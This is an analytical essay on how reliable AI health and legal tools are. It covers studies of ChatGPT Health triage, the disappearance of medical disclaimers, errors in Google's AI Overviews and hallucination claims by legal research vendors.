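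Parallel development is therefore the better explanation for the dates. The dedicated health products may also matter less than the attention they received suggests. Among people with early access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations still took place in ordinary ChatGPT. General chatbots had been answering medical questions since late 2022, and no company ever had to announce that they were ready to do so.

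### The triage test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product within days of its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and history, and one that added test results and examination findings. Three doctors independently decided how urgently each of the 60 cases needed care. The researchers then varied four details, with two options for each: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Testing each case under all 16 combinations produced 960 responses.

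ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. For half the cases, the doctors accepted only one level, and the 480 responses to those cases were as follows.

| Right answer | Cases | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
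| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% | 52% | – |

Overall, 66% of these responses were correct. A baseline that always answered "within 24–48 hours" would have been right on 10 of the 30 cases, or 33%. ChatGPT Health's error rate was thus 34%, against 67% for the baseline, which gives a skill of 1 − 34/67, or about 0.49. This figure depends on the researchers' mix of cases, but it is far above zero. In the other half of the cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, only 3 of 480 responses fell below the lower level.

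Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the product tends to choose answers near the middle of the scale, perhaps because its training data contained few extreme cases. This tendency produces right answers when the truth is in the middle and wrong ones at both ends. But it doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because the errors at the two ends look quite different.

ChatGPT Health sent many mild cases to a doctor because it lacked reassuring information. It recommended a doctor for 95% of the patients who needed only home care when it had just their symptoms, and for 34% when it also had test results. For a sore throat and a slight fever, it usually recommended a visit within two days, partly to check for strep. When it also had a negative strep test, it recommended staying at home every time. Few people with a sore throat already have a strep result, so the 95% figure is closer to what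 real users would experience. The harm is mostly unnecessary appointments, since ChatGPT Health sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

Test results did not help in the emergency cases. The four cases involved either an asthma attack that an inhaler had not controlled or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One ChatGPT Health explanation described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation but advised against going to the emergency department, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis cases, the chatbot sometimes named the condition correctly but still recommended waiting a day or two to see a doctor.

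The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses were correct. It seems to recognise emergencies that are already happening but miss ones that are still developing.

This also shows how much the 52% depends on the choice of scenarios. Over all six emergencies, the miss rate is 33 out of 192, or 17%. The later responses may have come from an updated model, and six scenarios are too few for either percentage to describe emergencies in general. The 16 conditions add little evidence because most of them hardly changed the answers. One referee argued in the published peer reviews that 960 responses to such similar prompts do not amount to 960 tests.

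One of the varied details, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, did affect the responses. When they had, the share of responses that shifted to a different level in the cases with two acceptable answers rose from 3% to 13%, though nearly all of these stayed within the range the doctors accepted.

ChatGPT Health also stated its confidence in each answer, averaging 79% on correct responses and 76% on wrong ones. When the researchers compared responses to the same case, stated confidence did not predict accuracy. A confidence threshold would therefore have done little to make the product withhold its wrong answers.

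The test's other serious finding is that the product's suicide warning appears inconsistently. OpenAI designed the product to show a banner linking to a crisis line when a user is at risk. The researchers tried seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no test results and in none when it contained normal ones, although normal blood tests have no bearing on the danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern inverted because the banner appeared less often in the more dangerous cases. The evidence for that is thin, since the banner appeared for one of the six more dangerous versions and three of the eight less dangerous ones. The evidence for inconsistency is much stronger.

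### The dispute over the answer format

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. It added that it continually updates the model.

The objection is partly fair. Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health, according to their supplement, to use only the information in the message and to pick exactly one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first. Real users don't write like that. But many do ask chatbots whether to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

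A journal referee suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and sorting its answers into the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it makes results easy to reproduce. They tried no other wording and listed the format among the study's limitations.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then ran something close to the referee's experiment in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave each model the original 60 cases, in the original wording or rewritten as a patient might describe them, and had it answer with a letter or in prose. Two AI judges converted the prose answers into letters. The table shows the share of all answers within the accepted range, then the share of emergencies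 for which the advice was not urgent enough.

| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | 82% correct, 17% of emergencies missed | 81% correct, 35% missed |
| **Patient's wording** | 84% correct, 21% missed | 79% correct, 50% missed |

Overall accuracy barely changes, while the emergency figure triples. Much of the reason is that the scale has no level for same-day care, between seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours and going to the emergency department now. When answering in prose, the models typically told the ketoacidosis patient who had no test results to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to take. The judges scored this as "within 24–48 hours", so it counted as a miss. Every miss in the patient's-wording prose format was same-day advice like this. Across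 all cases in that format, 60% of answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

An earlier version of the paper blamed the format more strongly, based on cases the researchers had written themselves. In one asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in all 25 of their prose answers but in no more than 6 of 25 when they had to choose a letter. On the original cases, however, models did better when choosing a letter than when answering in prose, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) also found that multiple choice helped some small models and hurt another.

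The format doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies, because the six general models missed only 17% under the same rules. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that they used only the basic version of each prompt, and that ChatGPT Health missed just one of the four emergencies in that version. But that comparison rests on only four answers, and the correct answer on the asthma case without test results was a lucky exception. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent letter in the other 15 of the 16 versions of that case.

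The doctors also disagreed about the asthma case. One doctor, who audited some of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues, did not think that a patient who could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler necessarily needed to go to an emergency department. If that doctor is right, the advice was defensible in most of the 33 misses. The three doctors in the original test followed asthma guidelines and agreed closely with each other across the 60 cases.

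The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and nobody has published a good one. A better test would let the chatbot ask its questions and give it scripted answers before scoring its advice. *CARE-Bench* similarly argues that testing a system at a single point cannot show whether it changes its advice as the patient reveals more.

### Real users, clinicians and newer models

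People may also describe their symptoms badly or misread good advice. An Oxford-led randomised trial had members of the public use general chatbots as medical assistants, and triage was wrong most of the time, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues cite such research to argue that their own tidy cases were, if anything, too easy. Ranji discusses both studies in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* and concludes that human clinicians still do better than chatbots at real-world triage.

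Results look better when a trained person, rather than the patient, uses the AI. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, an AI assistant reduced clinicians' errors. This is weak evidence for a product that patients use alone, because they often cannot recognise and discard a bad suggestion as a clinician can.

The most recent triage results are for respiratory problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, although OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Each chatbot gave 150 responses, 50 of them to high-risk cases. The advice was not urgent enough in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's high-risk responses, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of Grok's. These figures are rough because each is based on 50 responses, but the differences between products are large enough to matter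 to users, who have no easy way to learn about them. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the share of insufficiently urgent advice similarly ranged from 10% for ChatGPT to 22% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models on 50 cases, and they were right 89% of the time. Half of the cases were emergencies, so always recommending the emergency department would have been right 50% of the time. The models' skill, meaning the proportion by which they reduced that baseline's error rate, was 1 − 0.11/0.50, or 0.78. But the baseline never misses an emergency, so a chatbot can't be safer. It can only save people unnecessary trips, and it will miss some emergencies in doing so. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many it misses and what the user would otherwise have done. Even an imperfect chatbot may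 help someone who would have stayed at home, but it can't make someone safer who was already about to call an ambulance, and it could harm them by talking them out of it.

Chatbots' stated confidence has been no more informative in newer tests. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 confidence ratings, of which 96% were "high". The chatbots gave advice that was not urgent enough for 23 emergencies, and stated high confidence each time.

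OpenAI said in its July announcement that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, and that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a harder version of HealthBench. Like The Weather Company's claim to be more accurate than its competitors, these claims are comparisons, and a user cannot tell from them how many emergencies the model still misses.

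The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor among the low-stakes tasks where chatbots can help. These tasks make up most of the uses that OpenAI and Microsoft advertise, but the same chatbots also accept higher-stakes questions, such as those about chest pain.

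### Disappearing disclaimers

Chatbots used to warn users that their answers did not come from a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models from different years still did so. The study used 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines and 1,500 medical images (500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions). It tested about 15 models on the questions and about 15 on the images, running each item three times per model. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

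The paper reports that the share of answers to the questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The 2022 baseline is unreliable because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the decline also appears among OpenAI's models alone, whose warning rate on the medical questions fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. On mammograms, the rate for successive versions of GPT-4o fell from 11.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

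The 2025 figure for images is harder to accept because it doesn't match the paper's own breakdown. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave almost none, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. Weighting the four models and three kinds of image equally gives an average of about 10%. By that measure, disclaimers on images roughly halved from 2023 to 2025, and they nearly disappeared from all the models except Google's.

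Other researchers have found far higher rates. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, which used a similar definition, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 97% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 83% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert gave none in their answers about images. The rate evidently depends on the task, the wording of the prompt and what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues used the same prompts and definition throughout, so the trend they found is meaningful, but "under 1%" does not describe chatbots' medical answers in general.

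Chatbots also continued to refer people to doctors. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that highly urgent questions almost always led to an explicit or urgent referral. OpenAI and Microsoft still publish a warning, but they put it in their launch announcements, where someone who opens the app with chest pain will not see it.

### Why the warnings went

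O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study. He suggests that companies competing for users may drop disclaimers to win more trust, because people will then worry less about false medical advice. This is an outsider's informed guess. Nobody inside an AI company has admitted anything like what the Weather Channel scientist did, that honest rain forecasts would get the channel into trouble.

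The pattern across companies only partly fits the guess that competition caused the decline in disclaimers. On the text questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57% of answers in 2024, and its 2025 successor gave them in 2%, close to its rivals' rates, which looks like Google matching its competitors. But the yearly averages imply that Gemini 1.5 Pro, also a 2024 Google model, hardly ever gave one, which is odd if Google had a policy on disclaimers. On chest X-rays, Google's rate rose from 54% to 69% while its competitors' rates fell to zero. Some of the variation may be an unplanned result of how each model was trained, and Sharma and colleagues say they cannot tell which design changes caused the decline.

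Warnings may also have declined because better models need fewer of them. Sharma and colleagues found that the more accurately a model read the images, the fewer disclaimers it gave, with a correlation of −0.64. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, and anything that changed steadily between 2023 and 2025 would show a similar correlation. Accuracy also explains the earlier pattern poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached disclaimers to 81% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about medicines and drug interactions, and it is unlikely to have been nearly infallible on drug interactions.

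The old disclaimers may have done little good. If people ignore them, removing them does no harm and makes the answers shorter. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* gives this idea some support. Across ten invented eye emergencies, there was almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have been of little use to readers trying to spot dangerous answers.

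*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) describes an experiment on whether warnings change how people respond to medical advice. It used medical problems that had already led voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa to give potentially harmful recommendations. Some participants, chosen at random, also got a message telling them not to act on the advice without first talking to a doctor. The researchers then asked everyone what they would do, which is weaker evidence than what people do when they are ill. The wider evidence is mixed, according to *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. Some research found that people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional, while other work suggests that disclaimers alone may have minimal effect.

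The claim that users ignore all warnings is overstated, and competition remains a plausible but unproven reason for the warnings' removal. Warnings would be most useful if they appeared only on doubtful answers. Chatbots can't yet be relied on to place them this way, because those in the triage tests were about as confident when they missed an emergency as when they caught one.

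## Google's AI summaries at the top of search results

Unlike people who ask ChatGPT about a symptom, people who search for it on Google may get an AI answer without choosing one, because Google places a summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary links. Google had dominated search for more than a decade when it released these summaries to the American public in May 2024. The release is usually explained as a response to a competitor.

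### From ChatGPT to AI Overviews

Google had the technology for a chatbot before OpenAI made chatbots popular. Its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and in 2022 one of its engineers caused a public controversy by calling its LaMDA model sentient. ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 reportedly set off a "code red" at Google. On 6 February 2023, Google announced a test launch of Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). Later that week, a Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly".

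Liz Reid, a Google search executive, disputed part of this account when she testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company. According to Goodwin, in *Alternative facts?*, she denied that Google had rushed out Bard because Microsoft was about to announce AI answers in its search engine, Bing. She said the technology was very new and made mistakes, and "that's why we've been hesitant to put it forward".

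Her denial concerns Microsoft's announcement and leaves ChatGPT's release out of it. Her reason for the hesitation actually strengthens the case for competitive pressure. Google had held the technology back because it was unreliable, then announced it about ten weeks after a rival's launch, when it was still unreliable. (Bard got a question about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in its first public demonstration.)

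Google released the search summaries more slowly. It introduced them in May 2023 as an experiment called Search Generative Experience and released them generally a year later. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that they then seemed less common than at the start of the experiment, when almost any search triggered one. The year of public testing and the apparent drop in frequency suggest that Google was not acting in a panic.

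The antitrust case offers some evidence about how threatened Google felt. In his opinion on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) noted that no witness at the first trial, in autumn 2023, had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. Google had a motive to describe it that way, since a company accused of monopoly benefits from having a dangerous rival. By 2025 the threat was central to the case. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes Mehta's conclusion that chatbots were "a potential threat to Google's dominance" because they could meet many informational needs. But that finding concerns the market in 2025 and does not establish why Google launched Overviews in 2024.

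The threat was still small. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) cited testimony from an OpenAI executive that ChatGPT handled only a small fraction of the search queries that Overviews did. Mehta found that no rival had taken market share from Google. He also found that Google's American searches had risen by 1.5 to 2% since Overviews appeared, so the company might have wanted the feature even without a challenger. Competition explains the hurried chatbot well, and probably explains why Google put AI answers into search at all, but it explains much less about why they arrived in May 2024.

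### How a sound page can produce a false summary

Google's systems first decide whether a search should get an Overview. They are meant to show one only when it adds something to the ordinary results and when they have "high confidence in the quality of the responses", in the words of a Google statement quoted in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The search engine then finds relevant pages, and a version of Google's Gemini model writes an answer from them and attaches links.

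Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post published a couple of weeks after the launch, argued that Overviews largely avoid hallucination because they show only information backed up by top web results. It attributed most errors to misread queries, misread web pages and subjects with few good pages. This is a narrow definition of hallucination, since a summary that misreads a page and then cites it for a false statement also contains a hallucination in the usual sense.

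An AI Overview can be wrong even when the pages it links to are accurate, because the model still has to compose the text. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, gives the example of a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The Overview linked to the organisation's list of inductees, which included him, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction. Xu and colleagues found an Overview with the claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

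A model can also add something that none of the pages contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes answer from what it learned in training, or write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. They could not test either idea directly, but Overviews without citations scored about as well on their medical grading as those with them. If the model often doesn't use the pages, better pages will not improve its answers much.

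### Rocks, glue and Google's first restrictions

Within days of the launch, users were sharing Overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In its post, Google traced the rock advice to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so few serious pages covered the question. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the most alarming screenshots, including ones about smoking in pregnancy, were fake.

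Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions so that they would not trigger a summary, and it limited the use of satire and potentially misleading forum posts. It stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of queries where they had not proved helpful, and it tightened the conditions for showing them on health queries. It already aimed not to show them for hard news.

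These restrictions withhold Overviews for certain types of question, and they have worked unevenly. In late 2025, a man in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and Google answered in an Overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a newspaper article about it. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 7.5% for politics, where Google was evidently holding back, but 26.6% for health, about twice the overall rate.

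Google's reassurances about quality said little about how accurate Overviews were. It reported content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an Overview, but those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so a wrong date would not count. It also said that Overviews were about as accurate in its tests as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a passage from a web page, but it published no figure for either. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two on 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases, so equal accuracy is not very reassuring.

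### The liver-test searches

In January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation of health advice in Overviews. One summary included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should stay away from fatty food. Doctors normally recommend the reverse, and specialists warned that patients who followed the summary could be more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026).

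Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A person with liver disease could compare a result with the wrong range and put off seeing a doctor. After the report, Google removed the Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo (2026) found that both searches then showed short excerpts from ordinary results.

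Slightly reworded versions of the two questions still produced summaries, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* and Storyboard18. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that Google had removed only specific flagged phrases. Google declined to discuss individual removals, but told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites.

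### Abstaining after publicity

By removing the summaries, Google left searchers with the ordinary search results, as a system should when it cannot improve on them. But it did so for only two search queries. People can ask about a liver test in dozens of ways, and the evidence behind the answer is the same each time, so a summary that was unfit for one wording was probably unfit for most of the others.

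Publicity is also a poor way to choose which answers to withhold, because it exposes errors that are funny or that a journalist thought to check with a specialist. The rock advice became famous although hardly anyone had needed it, while a misleading range for a common blood test could stay up for a long time because the people relying on it had no way of noticing. Courts may find other errors. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, reported a ruling in June, but someone must also know that an answer was false before they can sue over it.

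Under abstention by measured confidence, Google would withhold any draft summary that fell below a set confidence threshold, without waiting for someone to report an error. It would first check against graded answers that the system's confidence scores matched how often it was right. Suppose that out of 100 summaries, 80 each have a 95% chance of being right and 20 each have a 60% chance. Showing all 100 would produce about 12 wrong answers, 4 from the first group and 8 from the second. A 90% threshold would cut the errors to about 4 by withholding the second group, but it would also withhold about 12 right answers. Reworded versions of a question would mostly be treated the same way.

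Google may already do something like this, since it says it requires high confidence. But it doesn't publish a threshold or any evidence that its confidence is calibrated, and any threshold for health questions seems to exclude very little. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. Overviews for the riskiest questions were the most likely to cite no source, at 17.6% compared with 6.4% for the least risky, though this gap was smaller among shorter questions.

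A confidence threshold might not have caught the liver-test summaries, because each number in them may have been correct for some people and the problem was what the summaries left out. A system that checked only whether its statements were true could be confident and well calibrated but still mislead people. To catch such cases, Google would also have to measure whether an answer was complete enough to act on.

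### Measured accuracy

The most recent independent test of Overviews, by Agnoli and colleagues, measured accuracy and completeness but covered only health. They took their questions from OpenAI's HealthBench and submitted them between 16 and 18 September 2026. Each question has doctors' criteria that add points for things a good answer should include and subtract points for specific errors. An AI model, GPT-4.1, applied the criteria and, on a sample of 3,000 judgements, agreed with doctors slightly more closely than the doctors agreed with one another.

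The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Of the lost accuracy points, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors, so the accuracy score does not mean that 46% of the answers were false. More worryingly, on 2,065 questions for which doctors had named a particular wrong or harmful claim to avoid, the Overview made such a claim 22.2% of the time. For one question, the claim to avoid was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Overviews did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% of 413 answers referred the person to care with appropriate urgency.

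HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, and their grading favours longer answers than Overviews usually give. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer and reached the same main conclusions. More importantly, they did not grade the ordinary search results by the same criteria. They found that the pages Overviews cited scored a little lower than the top five links on four of six measures of credibility. This compares only the sources, and does not measure how much better or worse off readers are with the summaries than with the links alone.

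Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran the best-known general test at the request of The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. AI models judged the results, and people checked a small sample. The Overviews gave the correct answer 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time when used alone, so access to search seems to help a great deal.

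Google objected that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains errors of its own and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers. This largely resolves the complaint about errors in the test, but not the one about what people search for. Everyday questions are probably easier than SimpleQA's, so 9% may well overstate the error rate in ordinary use.

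As the answers became more accurate, they also became harder to check. The share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Estimates of how often sources support the summaries vary widely. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims, Agnoli and colleagues for about 57% of cited statements, and Xu and colleagues for 89% of claims. Part of the difference comes from method, since Oumi compared each summary only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues searched the full text of every cited page they could retrieve. An unsupported claim may also be true. In Xu and colleagues' sample, cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims.

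### The error rate at the scale of search

The number of wrong answers a day is the number of daily searches multiplied by the share that get an Overview and the share of Overviews that are wrong. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. Press estimates differ mainly because they assume different shares of searches with an Overview. TechSpot's figure of 57 million wrong answers an hour requires an Overview on every search. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) estimated up to 225 billion a year, which is consistent with an Overview on half of searches.

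Google's figure for the share is blacked out in the public version of Mehta's opinion. The table uses those two assumptions and the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues measured. The right-hand column shows the results if everyday questions were much easier than Oumi's and only 2% of the answers were wrong, a rate chosen for illustration.

| Searches with an Overview | Wrong answers a day at 9% | Wrong answers a day at 2% |
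|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 billion | 274 million |
| Half | 616 million | 137 million |
| 13.7% | 169 million | 38 million |

Even the lowest figure is tens of millions a day, but the range is too wide to put much trust in any single number. The 13.7% is also uncertain because half of the trending searches were about sport. Searches phrased as questions produced an Overview 64.7% of the time.

These totals also include errors that people would have seen without Overviews. For example, an Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year is 1986. One of its sources, a Wikipedia page, gave both years, so someone who read that page instead might still not have known which was right. The harm Overviews do depends on how many errors they add to those in the ordinary results, minus the number they prevent, and nobody has published that figure.

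### Why Google had no health chatbot in early 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced health products in January 2026, Google did not follow. *ChatGPT's AI Health-Care Push Has a Fatal Flaw* (Olson, 2026) suggested that this was "perhaps" because Google knew from experience how badly such an effort could backfire. If so, Google would have matched its rivals but for its past errors.

The columnist's explanation is a guess, but the timing fits, since Google withdrew the liver-test summaries in the same week that Anthropic announced its product. However, Google's earlier partnership with b.well, the medical-records supplier, suggests that the company had not given up on the field. Its conduct in search fits the explanation even less. If Google had been worried about its record on health, it would presumably have cut back its health summaries. Instead, it removed the summaries for two search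 phrases, and eight months later it was still answering nearly every health question that Agnoli and colleagues asked.

Google may have had less need for a separate product because it already reached people with health questions through search. The lack of a separate Google product shows that companies don't automatically match a rival's launch, but it is poor evidence that embarrassment over past errors held Google back.

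## Legal research tools sold as free of invented citations

Google said its search summaries largely avoided hallucination. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant sellers of legal research in the United States, made stronger promises about the AI tools they sold to lawyers. Lawyers are unusually well placed to catch a false answer, because they are trained to read the sources and a court can punish them if they don't. If confident errors drive customers away in any market, they should in this one.

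### What the publishers promised

In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. That October, LexisNexis introduced Lexis+ AI, a chatbot that answers legal questions from the company's database of cases, statutes and commentary. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw, introduced AI-Assisted Research in November and a second chatbot, Ask Practical Law AI, in January 2024. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides written by the company's own lawyers.

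Magesh, Surani and colleagues collected the sellers' claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" and contrasted itself with "other vendors". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content within Westlaw, and one of its executives said its method reduced them "to nearly zero". Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, had said its assistant, CoCounsel, did not make up facts. None of these companies had published clear evidence for its claims.

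The companies' advertising is better evidence of competitive pressure than their launch dates. The launches were a month apart, too short a time for Thomson Reuters to have built its tool in response to LexisNexis's, so the dates don't show that either company rushed. A seller that contrasts itself with other vendors is competing on reliability, and once it promises no hallucinations, a rival that admits to a few will look worse even if its tool is better. When buyers can't test the tools, this competition favors the seller that promises the most. At least 41 of the 100 largest American law firms were using some form of AI by January 2024, so there were many buyers to compete for.

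### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The promises rested on a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model alone answers from its training, and if it has little information about an obscure case, it may invent a plausible date or ruling. A RAG system first searches for relevant documents. It typically converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the documents with the most similar numbers, and selects the passages that look most relevant. The model then receives these passages with the question and writes an answer with links to the documents. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the system can copy the year from the case record.

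Google's Overviews work in much the same way and share the weakness that the model still has to write the text. In law, a passage may also closely match the wording of a question but come from the wrong state, or from a decision that a higher court later reversed. Judges also spend much of an opinion describing arguments they go on to reject, so a sentence from a real case can be the opposite of what the court decided.

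Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a real citation. The retrieval step had probably matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the roughly 900-word order. The model then attributed the order to Wilgarten, although its summary implied that a Judge Ellis had made the decision. Judge Brinkema actually wrote the order.

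Software can guarantee that a link leads to a real document by looking the document up, but that check can't guarantee that the document supports the sentence beside it. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense. (LexisNexis may not have kept even this narrow promise, since they mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.) *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that for a legal claim to be reliable, the cited source must not only exist but also have authority for that claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of the proceedings.

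### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before testing the tools, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only those that caused errors. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice papers for the bar exam. Another 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the 22 was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach somebody's solar panels.

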